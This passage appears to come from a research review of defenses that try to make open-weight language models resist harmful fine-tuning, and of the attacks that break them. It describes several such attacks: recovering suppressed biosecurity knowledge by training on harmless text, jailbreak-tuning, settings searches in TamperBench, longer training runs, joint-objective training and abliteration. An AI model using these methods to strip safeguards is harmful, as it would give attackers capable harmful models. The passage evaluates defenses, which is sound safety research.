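Tamirisa and colleagues traced this problem to their data. The harmless text meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology that TAR was meant to suppress, so the two parts of the training worked against each other. They cleaned the data and released a second model. It scored between 24% and 28% in all the prompt formats when Qi and colleagues used letter scoring, and reading the full replies no longer revealed a jump in accuracy. Cleaning the data fixed this problem but didn't protect the second model from the fine-tuning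 attacks above, which Qi and colleagues ran on that version.

### Recovering knowledge from harmless data

Both teams described their methods as removing information from the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that didn't contain the information. If the information were gone, this training shouldn't bring it back.

For RepNoise, they used two sets of 100 examples from earlier research, neither of which contained harmful questions. One taught the model an obedient identity, as in the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other contained ordinary Alpaca examples known to weaken safety training. Fine-tuning on either set restored much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions, and took less computing than the largest attack in the original RepNoise paper. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this kind. The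 results may differ because of the training settings, but an attacker can choose the settings that work.

For TAR, the harmless data was biology text that the defense had used to preserve the model's general knowledge. Training on this text recovered most of the accuracy on the biosecurity questions. The training more likely undid the defense's suppression of this knowledge than taught it anew. A language model had sorted the biology text into hazardous and harmless, so some relevant material might have slipped through. But with some configurations and seeds, the same training also restored accuracy on cybersecurity questions, which biology text is very unlikely to have taught.

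Not all harmless training has this effect. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in economics, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on the hazardous questions. An ordinary customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task might well leave the safeguard in place.

### The cost to ordinary use

The second TAR model resisted changes of prompt format better, but it answered basic biology questions with nonsense. When asked what microbiology is, it produced unrelated words and fragments of code. Qi and colleagues also tested both TAR models on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had. For each test, they tried two prompt formats and reported the result more favorable to the model.

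| Test | Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The defended model's MMLU score fell moderately, but other tests showed that it had become nearly useless for some common tasks, often because its answers turned into gibberish. It was also less likely than the original model to refuse general harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have made the model forget some of its earlier safety training, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

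Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed, the attacked model also did badly on ordinary subjects. They consider this acceptable because preserving capability is the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that an honest user whose data included some restricted material could also end up with a poor model. Damage present before any attack affects everyone who downloads the model.

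### The dispute over 500 and 1,000 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper after these tests and confirmed that the results of 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the data. They traced the problem to a software library that had replaced the seeds they set with a default one, so the test attacks used only data orders that also occurred in the simulated attacks used to train the defense.

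With the error corrected, they report that TAR still holds across different data orders for 500 steps against nearly all their attacks. Training against simulated attacks of 64 steps thus produced resistance to attacks almost eight times as long, which earlier methods hadn't achieved. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, so the two sets of results are largely compatible. TAR delays many attacks for several hundred steps, and then the outcome becomes unpredictable.

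That delay adds little processor time to an attack. Qi and colleagues roughly estimate that one of the standard 1,000-step attacks took 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A data-center processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in less than 40 minutes, and going from 500 steps to 1,000 adds less than 20 minutes. The delay might stop someone who gives up after a single short attempt, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who had a serious use for the model. The revised list of attacks also leaves out the gentler schedule that Qi and colleagues designed, so TAR's resistance to it at 500 steps remains untested.

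Rosati and colleagues had already warned that RepNoise should not yet count as a comprehensive defense. Their warnings about learning rates, data quantities and unfamiliar datasets covered many ways to break it, but not the shuffling result, because those attacks used the same data and learning rates as the paper's main tests.

### What one failed attack can show

A failed attack shows that one training run, with a particular seed, program and schedule, didn't succeed. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five. A researcher who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defense hold. An attacker who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, since

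1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Repeating the test helps, but it takes many runs to show that an attack rarely works. After five failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is still 45%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 failures and no successes, and the result covers only one attack configuration. Attackers with the weights can repeat a run as often as they can pay for it, and nobody sees their failures or closes their account.

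If the loss explodes at the start of an attack, as it did with TAR, the attack may have failed because the training was unstable, and a more careful run could succeed. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers study how a defense works and design attacks against that mechanism. They also recommend using well-tested training code, running several seeds and reporting the worst result.

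A single successful attack can disprove a broad claim about a defense, but it doesn't make a narrower claim worthless. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to burglary ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a model resists a stated range of attacks for a stated number of steps. Li and colleagues suggest that alignment-stage defenses may share limits against adaptive attackers. However, the failures of RepNoise and TAR are direct evidence about only those two methods, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

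## Testing many attack settings: TamperBench

Qi and colleagues chose their changes to the RepNoise and TAR attacks by hand. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for damaging attack settings and ran it on 21 open-weight models, five with built-in defenses. The benchmark grew out of SafeTuneBed, the toolkit for comparing defenses.

### Models, attacks and trials

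The 16 models without added defenses come from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each base model is paired with a version that its developer trained further to follow instructions. The five defended models are variants of Llama 3 8B, and TamperBench uses the weights released by each defense's designers. The defenses are TAR, ReFAT, circuit breakers, CRL and LAT. The last four train a model in various ways to keep refusing, or to produce nothing useful, when something disturbs its internal activations.

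Hossain and colleagues attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA. Two more do the same with harmful examples, and a fifth uses harmful examples translated into French. Three use jailbreak-tuning, which adds a cue like those in jailbreak prompts to the harmful training examples, so that the model learns to comply when a prompt contains the cue. The ninth, an embedding attack, adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

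TamperBench runs 40 trials for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, using the results of earlier trials to choose later settings. The trials vary the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps (up to 1,024), the prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. After each trial, TamperBench measures harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score and capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

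The team then discards every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, and reports the most harmful of the rest. For example, a model that starts at 0.45 must still score at least 0.405. A model's worst case is its highest harmfulness score across all nine attacks.

TamperBench searched over settings for eight attacks on each of 21 models, for a total of 6,720 trials. It used fixed settings for the embedding attack because one run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The search included the two attacks that use harmless text, so their results show the most damage that any of the tested settings caused, not what a typical customer would cause by accident.

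### Why search for settings?

A single fixed attack tries one combination of settings out of a very large number. Trying more settings, like repeating an attack with new seeds, gives the attacker more chances to succeed. If 5% of the available settings break a defense, 40 random picks have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and a search that learns from its earlier trials should do better.

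The most damaging settings also differ from model to model. A learning rate that removes one model's refusals might barely affect a second and make a third produce gibberish. If a researcher attacks all three with that rate, the second model will look resistant when the rate was only a poor choice for it. Searching for the most damaging settings separately for each model makes the comparison fairer and is closer to what an attacker with the weights would do.

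Reporting the best of 40 trials slightly exaggerates harmfulness, because the highest score is partly due to luck. That is a reason to ignore differences of a few hundredths between models, but it can't explain a rise of several tenths.

### Why limit the loss of capability?

Without the 10% limit, the search would favor settings that stop a model from refusing by severely damaging its capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B from full harmful fine-tuning lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The StrongREJECT judge also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, but a damaged model can still write nonsense that sounds confident.

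Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An attacker who needs only one narrow skill might accept a bigger loss than the benchmark allows, while one who wants a good general assistant might accept only a smaller one.

TamperBench also uses MMLU-Pro as a proxy for every other ability. In trials where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases, depending on the test. So the models in trials that the limit rejects had mostly lost other skills too, but this doesn't show that the models in accepted trials had kept theirs. Losses can differ between skills, as when TAR lowered Llama 3's score in school mathematics far more than its score on MMLU.

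### The worst case for 21 models

All 21 models, including the five with defenses, had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the benchmark's authors, also worked on the paper that introduced jailbreak-tuning, but the benchmark used the same number of trials and the same judge for every fine-tuning attack.

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama 3 8B. It also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack, from 0.45 to about 0.18. Part of this drop came from the answer format, since 22% of the TAR model's responses did not give the required answer letter. But when a language model graded the full responses, the score rose only to 0.24, and the other four defended models all scored at least 0.40.

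The low starting score makes TAR's improvement hard to interpret. A ten percent drop from 0.18 is about ten questions out of 560, so an attacked TAR model could score 0.162 and still pass the capability limit. The same score would have disqualified any attack on the undefended model. A model this weak may also write vaguer harmful answers, which would lower its StrongREJECT score without making it more likely to refuse. Some of the 0.12 may therefore reflect damage to the model rather than resistance to the attack.

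TAR's advantage looked larger in an earlier version of the paper, where it lowered the worst case by 0.21. The attacks in that version were weaker, because the openly harmful LoRA attack used only 64 examples and jailbreak-tuning mixed 2% harmful examples with 98% harmless text. In the current version, both attacks use 1,350 examples, all harmful, which is more realistic for open weights. Other parts of the benchmark also changed, including the number of MMLU-Pro questions, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

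Ordinary instruction training had no consistent effect. In a second set of scores, from a smaller judge model that anyone can run locally, the average across malicious attacks was 0.03 to 0.13 lower for the instruction-trained Qwen3 models than for their base versions, but 0.03 to 0.17 higher for the instruction-trained Llama models. In the earlier version of the paper, the Llama models refused about equally often with and without instruction training, and the instruction-trained ones seemed to score higher because they wrote better answers. A more capable model can therefore be rated less tamper-resistant even if its refusals are no easier to remove.

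### Seven defenses on three models

The five released models show how well defenses worked on Llama 3 8B with the settings their designers chose. To compare defenses on other models, Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven alignment-stage defenses and applied them to three starting models. They first checked each re-implementation in a narrower test, usually one close to what the defense's designers had used. Scores in the table are StrongREJECT scores unless another measure is given.

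| Defense | What it does | Result of the team's check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces what a simulated harmful training step teaches the model | Llama 2 7B after a LoRA attack: 0.03, compared with 0.18 undefended |
| CRL | Pushes the activations for different harmful prompts close together, so the model can't answer them in detail | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into text that the model finds more predictable | Llama 3.1 8B after a LoRA attack: 0.37, compared with 0.58 undefended |
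| RSN-Tune | Trains only the neurons that respond to harmful requests, on refusals | No improvement found |
| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text | Held against 10 harmful examples; 50 or 100 also reduced capability |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs the activations in safety-relevant layers during safety training | Llama 2 7B gave 7% harmful answers after training with a 10% harmful share |
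| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | Average over five attacks: 0.717, compared with 0.760 undefended |

Six of the seven defenses had at least some effect in these checks, so faulty re-implementation is not an obvious explanation for the results of the main test. The seventh, RSN-Tune, showed no benefit even with its designers' original code. But the checks were not very demanding. The attack that Booster withstood raised the undefended model only to 0.18, far below the worst case for any model in the main test.

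Most of this protection disappeared under the full search. On the two models the paper discusses by name, four of the seven defenses left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's, a difference too small to matter to an attacker.

CTRL and T-Vaccine also severely damaged Llama 3 8B before any attack. Both reduced its MMLU-Pro score from about 0.4 to about 0.08, which is no better than guessing, since most of the questions have ten options. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from the worked examples in its prompt instead of answering the question. Fine-tuning on the same data without CTRL's rewriting step had the same effect, so the data or the training settings are more likely to be the cause than CTRL's central idea. The T-Vaccine paper measured capability only after further fine-tuning on a user's task, and the model may not have been meant for use before that.

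A test of tamper resistance means little for models in this state. Ten percent of a score of 0.08 is four or five questions out of 560, so chance largely determines whether a trial stays within the limit.

### One defense, two attack strengths

These results seem to conflict with the success that defense designers regularly report. To investigate, Hossain and colleagues weakened their attack to 64 training steps with a harmful share of 2%. They found the best settings for this weak attack on the undefended model and kept them fixed. They then ran 30 trials with different defense settings to find those that left the model least harmful after the attack.

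With the tuned version of Booster, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weakened attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score still reached at least 0.82 under full-strength attacks. The paper doesn't specify whether 0.56 is the score of the undefended model or of Booster at its default settings.

| | Weakened attack | Full-strength attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share | 2% | Up to 100% |
| Training steps | 64 | Up to 1,024 |
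| Harmfulness of Qwen3-8B with tuned Booster | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |

The attacks differ greatly in how many harmful examples they train the model on. With equal batch sizes, the longest full-strength run has 16 times as many steps and up to 50 times as many harmful examples per step, for a total of up to 800 times as many, counting repeats.

A defense that slows an attack down would produce both results. Suppose a model loses its refusals after training on 15 harmful examples, and a defense raises this number to 300. An attack with 20 harmful examples succeeds on the undefended model and fails on the defended one, so the defense seems to work perfectly. An attack with 1,350 examples breaks both models, so the defense seems to do nothing. In both tests, the defense raised the number of examples needed by a factor of 20, but neither test could show this because 20 examples is far below the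 new threshold and 1,350 is far above it.

Booster's design fits this explanation. Its training simulates the effect of one harmful step from the model's current weights. After hundreds of real steps, the weights may have changed so much that the simulation no longer predicts the next step's effect well.

In the weakened test, the team also fixed the attack before choosing the defense's settings, and then had 30 tries to tune the defense against it. Security tests usually fix the defense first, as the benchmark's main search does when it tunes each attack on the model it targets. Booster's 0.07 is therefore optimistic even for short attacks with little harmful data. An attacker who kept the 64 steps and 2% share but adjusted the other settings to the tuned model might well have done better.

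The weakened test is still useful because its conditions resemble a fine-tuning service that limits the length of training and filters out most harmful examples. In that situation, a drop from 0.56 to 0.07 would be valuable. But the figure isn't evidence about people who download the weights and face no such limits.

Testing at two attack strengths also leaves a wide range between them untested, and a defense that fails after 100 steps is less useful than one that fails after 900. *TamperTest*, another benchmark for open-weight models, measures safety and capability throughout the fine-tuning run rather than only before and after it. It combines the measurements into a single score, the tamper resistance integral, for comparing models. The measurements taken during the run can show when a defense starts to fail, which the highest score from 40 finished runs doesn't show.

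### Gaps in the benchmark

All the defenses in these tests try to make a model keep refusing. Hossain and colleagues did not evaluate models that never learned dangerous knowledge, for example because the developer filtered it out of the pre-training text. Fine-tuning such a model to comply doesn't by itself teach it the missing knowledge, so the failures of refusal training don't directly apply to it. The toolkit could also evaluate these models.

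Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. TamperBench extended the attacks to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but all five released defenses protect the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some defenses may work better on larger models, which have more room to separate harmful abilities from useful ones, although nothing in the benchmark suggests this.

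The search also keeps the training examples fixed and varies only how the model trains. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples in a LoRA attack from 64 to 3,000, which raised the highest scores to about 0.7 but sometimes reduced the model's capability. Allowing other optimizers made little difference. A search over both data and settings would probably find worse cases than the benchmark reports.

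Nobody designed the nine attacks with a particular defense in mind. The search program tries settings and keeps those that work, without using any knowledge of why a defense resists. It would not produce an attack like the one Qi and colleagues used against TAR, which trains on harmless biology text to bring back suppressed knowledge. This makes little difference for the defenses in the benchmark, because they failed anyway. But a future defense that did well on TamperBench would still need testing against the mechanism-based attacks that Qi and colleagues recommend.

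The nine attacks also omit abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress its refusals without training on harmful examples. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, two of them with built-in safeguards, against two attacks that need no training. One combined a malicious system prompt with a prewritten start to the answer, and the other suppressed refusals in the model's internal representations. Both require far fewer resources than fine-tuning, yet harmful responses increased greatly even in models with safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning.

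## Training for longer: six defenses on four models

TamperBench changed many attack settings at once, so its results don't show how much of a defense's failure comes from longer training alone. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of longer training more directly by running the same attack on models protected by six alignment-stage defenses and measuring harmfulness and capability at intervals until the end of the run. The attacker trains only on harmful examples, ignores how the defenses work and keeps training. The paper also reviews fifteen defenses and argues that they share a weakness that longer training should expose.

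### Blocking harmful learning or making it costly

A successful attack has to produce a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can work by preventing either. Twelve of the fifteen defenses, including Vaccine, VAA, Booster, RepNoise and TAR, mainly try to stop the model from learning to give harmful answers. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, try to make harmful training destroy the model's general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues call the first approach anchoring and the second self-destruction.

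Let H be the model's loss on harmful answers and C its loss on ordinary tasks. The attacker trains the model to lower H. An anchoring defense tries to keep H high, while a self-destruction defense may let H fall as long as C rises at the same time.

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave up on anchoring. They used 500 harmful examples to fine-tune Llama 2 models protected by RepNoise and by another method for removing harmful knowledge. Both models were at first less harmful than an undefended one, but their harmful scores soon caught up, and after 400 steps their losses were about the same as without a defense. Yi and colleagues conclude that removing selected knowledge can't work while the model keeps its general ability to learn, so a defense should make the model lose that ability when someone trains it on harmful data. A simpler explanation would also fit the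 results. The defenses may have suppressed the harmful knowledge without removing it, as Qi and colleagues' tests of RepNoise suggested.

### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen defenses to four templates, each a loss that the developer minimizes before release. All four include a standard alignment loss, A(θ), which is low when the model with weights θ refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. The templates differ in how they prepare the model for an attacker.

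**Resisting small changes.** The developer minimizes

max A(θ + δ) + λC(θ)

where the maximum is over all disturbances δ in a limited set, and λ sets the weight of ordinary capability. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during alignment. It looks for the disturbance of a given size that does the most damage and trains the model to refuse anyway. VAA disturbs the weights instead, and gives extra attention to whichever group of safety examples the model currently handles worst.

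The defense trains the model to withstand changes only up to the limit on δ. Suppose that limit is one unit, and each attack step moves the model 0.01 units in the same direction. After 100 steps the model reaches the limit, and the developer's training doesn't cover any further change.

**Removing harmful information.** The developer minimizes

A(θ) − βH(θ) + αP(θ)

where P measures how much useful information remains in the activations for harmful text, and α and β are weights. RepNoise is the main example. This loss changes the activations of the model that the developer releases. It can't stop later training from building useful ones again.

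**Looking ahead.** The developer simulates an attack that turns θ into θ′, then minimizes

A(θ) + λR(θ′)

where R penalizes an undesirable result of the simulated attack. Booster takes one harmful training step and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. If that loss is 3.0 before the step and 2.6 after it, for example, the penalty applies to the difference of 0.4. Booster can make the difference small by finding weights at which harmful training makes little progress, but it checks only that first step.

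CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but wants the model to fall apart after it. The penalty is

−log p(e | context)

averaged over positions in ordinary conversations, where e is a fixed token such as "error" and p is its probability after the simulated step. The penalty is smallest when the model answers everything with "error". The ordinary alignment loss keeps the released model working, so the collapse should happen only if someone starts training it on harmful data. TAR's simulated attacks are longer, but still far shorter than a real one can be.

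**Coupling harm to damage.** The developer minimizes

A(θ) + K(θ)

where K ties progress on harmful answers to losses on ordinary tasks. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this directly in SEAM. If gₕ is the gradient of the harmful loss and g꜀ the gradient of the loss on ordinary data, they train the model to make the cosine similarity between the two negative. An attacker's small step of size η along −gₕ changes the ordinary loss by about

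−η(gₕ · g꜀)

This is positive when the gradients point in opposing directions, so a training step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. SEAM adds a term that raises the model's loss on harmful data before release, so the attacker has to take more steps and damages the model more in the process.

SDD relies on data that pairs harmful requests with irrelevant answers, rather than on gradients. According to *SDD* (2025), malicious fine-tuning then markedly reduces the model's general capability, while users with harmless purposes notice no effect.

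In both cases, the developer creates the link at the released weights and cannot maintain it. SEAM's gradients may oppose each other at first and stop doing so once the attacker has moved the model far enough.

This argument explains why longer training might defeat all these defenses, but doesn't prove that it must. Any training before release uses a finite set of simulated threats, but models often generalize beyond their training. TAR, for example, resisted many attacks that were longer than those in its training. The templates are also somewhat loose. Zloczower and colleagues list the defense AntiDote under the first template in their overview but describe it as an example of the third. Experiments are needed to show how far protection extends beyond the developer's training.

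### Harmfulness plotted against attack budget

Most tests of fine-tuning defenses report only the model's harmfulness at the end of a fixed-length attack. Zloczower and colleagues instead plot harmfulness and capability against the amount of training, and call the result a cost curve. The idea comes from earlier work on inputs designed to fool machine-learning models. Nicholas Carlini and other security researchers had advised testers to check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't raise the success rate, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

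A made-up example shows what such a curve can reveal. Each cell gives a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, then accuracy on an ordinary exam with four options per question.

| Training examples seen, counting repeats | No defense | Defense that delays | Defense that triggers collapse | Defense that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05, 60% | 0.05, 60% | 0.05, 60% | 0.05, 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.45, 59% | 0.06, 60% | 0.08, 57% | 0.06, 60% |
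| 5,000 | 0.52, 59% | 0.30, 59% | 0.25, 40% | 0.06, 60% |
| 27,000 | 0.53, 58% | 0.52, 58% | 0.50, 27% | 0.07, 59% |

A researcher who stopped training at 1,000 examples would report three similar successes. By 27,000 examples, the attacker has a useful harmful model in the first two columns, a broken model in the third, and a model that still refuses in the last. A researcher who measured only harmfulness could not tell whether a defense had delayed the attack or the model had collapsed.

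### The 72 runs

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning follow the first template. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, and SDD is designed so that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general abilities. None of the six uses the second template. Qi and colleagues had already broken its main example, RepNoise.

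The team fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA for three epochs on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They used three learning rates, which made 72 defended runs (6 defenses × 4 models × 3 learning rates), and fine-tuned the undefended models the same way. They measured StrongREJECT scores and capability at 21 checkpoints.

At the end of training, all 72 defended models were more harmful than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.022 to 0.520, with an average increase of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one with 0.528, so by then the defenses made practically no difference to the harmfulness score.

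The comparison with the undefended model matters more than the fact that the score rose in all 72 runs. An increase of 0.022 counts as a rise but would hardly help an attacker. The score would also rise with a defense that never worked, so a higher final score alone doesn't show that protection wore off. The 72 runs are also not independent, because they come from 24 defended models, each attacked at three learning rates. Still, an average rise of 0.372 is far too large to dismiss.

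The team tried to give the defenses a fair chance, using the designers' code where it was available. Before running the attack, they chose the versions of Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning that best combined low harmfulness with good capability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the model from the end of defensive training, so a more thorough search might have found better versions of those two.

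SAM-unlearning needed more adaptation. It was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues retrained it to suppress harmful answers from BeaverTails. The results are therefore evidence of how the training method performs on this new task, not of how well the original version protects against someone trying to recover biology knowledge.

The attack is longer than those in the designers' own tests, though not always by much. Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP with up to 500 harmful examples over 20 epochs, so training used at most 10,000 examples, counting repeats. The new experiment used 27,000, with 18 times as many different examples.

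Booster had already failed against stronger attacks in TamperBench, and Zhang and colleagues had seen fine-tuning-stage defenses weaken over more epochs. The new experiment adds results from throughout the attack for a wider range of alignment-stage defenses, using the same data each time.

### One defense that held on one model

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception. Its StrongREJECT score stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint for all three learning rates. VAA did not protect the other models as well. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, VAA and the other five defenses all ended within 0.013 of the undefended score.

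Nothing in the template explains the difference. VAA prepares a model for bounded changes to its weights, as SAM-unlearning does, and Zephyr has about as many parameters as the other three models. VAA may have moved Zephyr into an unusually stable state, or the attack settings may have suited the other models better. A search like TamperBench's, with settings chosen separately for Zephyr, could help decide between these explanations.

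Repeating the attacks a few times with new random seeds would also help, because each of the 72 results comes from one run. An earlier version of the paper reported results from three seeds for the attack on VAA on Qwen3. The share of harmful responses rose by 0.239 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.285, so the results varied widely between seeds. If they vary as much on Zephyr, another seed might defeat VAA there. The low scores at three learning rates make that less likely, but Qi and colleagues' experience with RepNoise and TAR is a good reason to check.

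### Attacks that damaged the model

In several of the other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general capability, so these runs were at least partial successes for the defense. They also match what CTRAP and SDD were designed to do.

Capability loss, like harmfulness, needs to be compared with that of an undefended model. If a high learning rate damages both models equally, the defense deserves no credit for the damage. The attacker can also choose among checkpoints and learning rates, so a defense has failed if any of them produces a model that is both highly harmful and capable, even if further training destroys that capability.

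SEAM, which was not among the six defenses, did well in a much longer test by its designers, Wang and colleagues. They attacked a protected Llama 2 7B for up to 50,000 steps, 200 times as many as in their standard attack. The table gives a classifier's harmfulness score and the average score on four ordinary benchmarks. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 4% for harmfulness and 51% on the benchmarks.

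| Attack steps | Harmfulness, higher learning rate | Capability, higher learning rate | Harmfulness, lower learning rate | Capability, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 9.7% | 40.5% | 6.3% | 45.5% |
| 12,500 | 0.0% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 39.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 25.7% |

Here longer training made the attacker worse off, because the model produced incoherent text rather than harmful answers. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 epochs of further training on 10,000 examples, but its capability score was still only about half the original.

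This is the strongest evidence against the idea that every defense only delays an attack. However, it comes from the team that designed the defense, and the results before the collapse are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its capability exceeds 30%. Two of the six results in the table avoid that label by less than half a percentage point of harmfulness.

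On other models, some attacks exceeded the threshold. A protected Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.5% for harmfulness and 40.4% for capability after one standard attack, and a protected Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.6% and 35.5% after another. These are still large improvements on the undefended models, which scored about 78% for harmfulness and kept more of their capability. But an attacker may be able to use the harmful ability that remains before the collapse.

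SEAM also offers almost no protection against abliteration, which doesn't follow the gradients that the defense manipulates. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the original. Further training on 500 more varied refusals lowered the rate to 36%. Withstanding 50,000 training steps therefore has limited value for a developer whose attackers can choose a different method.

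### The earlier version and its joint objective

Zloczower and colleagues originally made a different argument. Their first version, *One Step to the Side*, claimed that the defenses fail because they assume an attacker who optimizes only for harmful answers. A more sensible attacker would train for harmfulness and ordinary capability together, minimizing

H(θ) + λC(θ)

Developers already use the second term to keep their models useful, and suitable harmless data is public. This term could help the attacker overcome anchoring by supplying an extra signal that may move the model out of a region where harmful training makes little progress. It could also help against self-destruction, because it penalizes the collapse that this defense relies on.

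A simple calculation shows how this could undo a coupling like SEAM's. Suppose the gradients of H and C both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c. A small step of size η against the sum of the two gradients reduces each loss by about

η(1 + c)

With c = −0.5, training on H alone reduces the harmful loss by η but increases the ordinary loss by 0.5η. Training on H and ordinary data together reduces both losses by 0.5η, so the attacker makes slower progress but no longer damages the model. The combined step reduces neither loss only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

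The first version reported that this attack raised the share of harmful responses by between 0.200 and 0.738 on every defended model tested. Capability mostly stayed close to its level before the attack. Models protected by CTRAP did not collapse as intended, and their average benchmark scores rose by 0.016 to 0.029.

The largest increase, 0.738, is misleading. It came from a published model whose designers had trained it to forget hazardous biology, not to refuse the requests in this test. Fine-tuning also raised that model's average score on ordinary benchmarks by 0.263. The model was probably in poor condition before fine-tuning, so part of the rise in harmful answers may reflect a recovered ability to write coherently.

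The later version drops this attack from its main text and tests only longer training on harmful examples. It keeps the two strategies and four templates but now attributes the failures to the attacker eventually leaving the region the developer prepared for.

### Whether the joint objective was necessary

The main experiment in the first version had no control run with the same harmful examples, training length and settings but without the second term, so it could not show that this term made the difference. It did include ordinary attacks, with settings from each defense's own paper, to check that the defenses worked as claimed. The table compares the increases in the share of harmful responses.

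| Defense | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, joint | Qwen3 8B, ordinary | Qwen3 8B, joint | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.340 | 0.416 |
| CTRAP | 0.029 | 0.229 | 0.020 | 0.324 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| SDD | 0.570 | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.785 | 0.693 |
| VAA | 0.565 | 0.707 | 0.439 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 0.705 |
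| Vaccine | −0.002 | 0.701 | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.707 |

SDD and VAA failed badly against the ordinary attacks on all three models, so breaking them didn't require the joint objective. The ordinary attack on SDD used only 100 harmful examples, and the model's average benchmark scores changed by less than 0.02. This contradicts *SDD*'s claim that malicious fine-tuning makes the model's capability collapse, at least for these models and benchmarks.

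The strongest evidence for the joint attack comes from CTRAP, which held up well against the ordinary attack on every model but failed against the joint one. The same is true of Vaccine on Llama 2 and Qwen3. But the two attacks differed in much more than their objective. Counting repeats, the joint attack on CTRAP used about 30 times as many harmful examples as the ordinary one, so some or all of its advantage could come from the extra training.

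Most of the ordinary attacks already mixed ordinary data with harmful data. In the attacks on Booster, CTRAP, VAA and Vaccine, only a tenth of the training data was harmful. A comparison with these attacks is therefore weak evidence of what happens when an attacker adds ordinary data to a purely harmful set.

The first version contains one closer comparison, on Qwen3 protected by Vaccine. Over five epochs, harm-only training reduced the harmful loss from 1.96 to 1.93 and then stopped improving. Joint training reached 1.79 after one epoch and finished at 1.74. This supports the idea that the extra term can help a model out of a flat region. But the comparison covers one defense on one model, and it measures loss on a small batch of examples rather than how harmful the model's answers were.

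Another test in the first version kept the harm-only objective but changed the learning-rate schedule. It raised harmful responses from SDD models by 0.639 to 0.709, about as much as the joint attack. Because SDD had already failed against an ordinary attack, the test adds little evidence about whether a special schedule was necessary, but it confirms that the attacker didn't need a second objective.

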